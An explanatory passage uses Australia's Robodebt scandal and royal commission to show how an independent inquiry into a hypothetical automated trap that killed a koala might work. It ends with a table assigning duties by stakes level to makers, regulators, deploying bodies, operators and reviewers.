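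From 2015, the Australian federal government used a method later known as Robodebt to look for overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and honestly claimed benefits in the second half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had no work. The government sent a debt notice and left the person to prove it wrong, often with payslips from years earlier.

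Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was inconsistent with the law. Tribunal members later ruled against some of the debts. The department didn't appeal, and the rulings were not made public. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials misled his office. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to refund about 470,000 debts.

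The full account came from a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses and documents. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led it. She questioned former ministers, senior officials and government lawyers, and heard from people who had received the notices and from the families of two young men who had killed themselves. In her July 2023 report, she traced who had known what and when, criticised individuals by name and made 57 recommendations. In a sealed chapter, she referred some people for possible civil or criminal action. The Australian Public Service Commission later found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had already left.

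Robodebt's arithmetic was simple, so inspecting the software would have explained very little. The important facts were in legal advice, emails and briefings to ministers. It took someone from outside the department, with the power to demand those papers, to put them together.

Nobody will hold a royal commission for a koala. But a small inquiry by someone who works for neither the maker nor the park service could ask similar questions:

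1. What do the trap's records and the animal's body show about what happened?
2. How did the software, setting and site differ from those in the test?
3. Who approved the trap for this place, and what did they know about koalas there?
4. Had anyone warned of this, and who read the warning?
5. Did everyone do what the rules required?
6. Where else is the same software running, and who has told the people using it?
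7. Who will change what, by when, and who will check?

If everyone followed the rules and the koala died anyway, the people who wrote the rules owe part of the explanation. The inquiry should publish its findings, since other managers use the same trap. It should also report to a body that can disarm every trap running that software.

### Who should do what

The model below gives each party duties that match its powers. The maker answers for the software because it issues the updates, and the operator answers for the site. Duties accumulate from left to right across the columns, which are based on the stakes ratings that count only mistakes. Also counting the target's death would move many deployments one column to the right.

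A party that neglects its duties should lose something it values. The maker could lose permission to lease traps, and the deploying body could lose permission to use them. An operator who followed the tested procedure and promptly reports a mistake should face no penalty for it, or operators will stop reporting mistakes.

| Party | Low or medium stakes | High stakes, in addition | Very high stakes, in addition |
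|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Publish error rates by species and known weaknesses; announce every software change; help to investigate misfires | Pay for independent tests of each major version; install no update without the deploying body's consent | Give the regulator's experts access to the software; compensate for harm from software errors regardless of fault |
| Regulator | Decide who may use the device; set the test and the error limit; collect and publish misfire reports | Approve each site and each major version; make unannounced inspections | Refuse permission unless independent evidence covers the species at risk; investigate every wrongful death and publish the findings |
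| Deploying body | Name the person who makes the release decision and can reverse it; pay for testing and checks | Have a senior manager sign; consult neighbours; compensate owners without proof of fault | Have the head of the organisation sign; invite an outside expert to challenge the decision first |
| Operator | Complete the training; set up the device as tested; keep records; report misfires | Visit captures promptly; after harm to a pet or a threatened animal, disarm the device and preserve the evidence | Kill nothing until the reviewers have approved; refuse to work without them |
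| Reviewer | Check photographs or samples at set intervals; report mistakes to the regulator as well as the employer | Examine each held animal before deciding; pass regular tests with known answers | Have proven skill at telling the two species apart; decide independently of a second reviewer, with either able to stop the kill |
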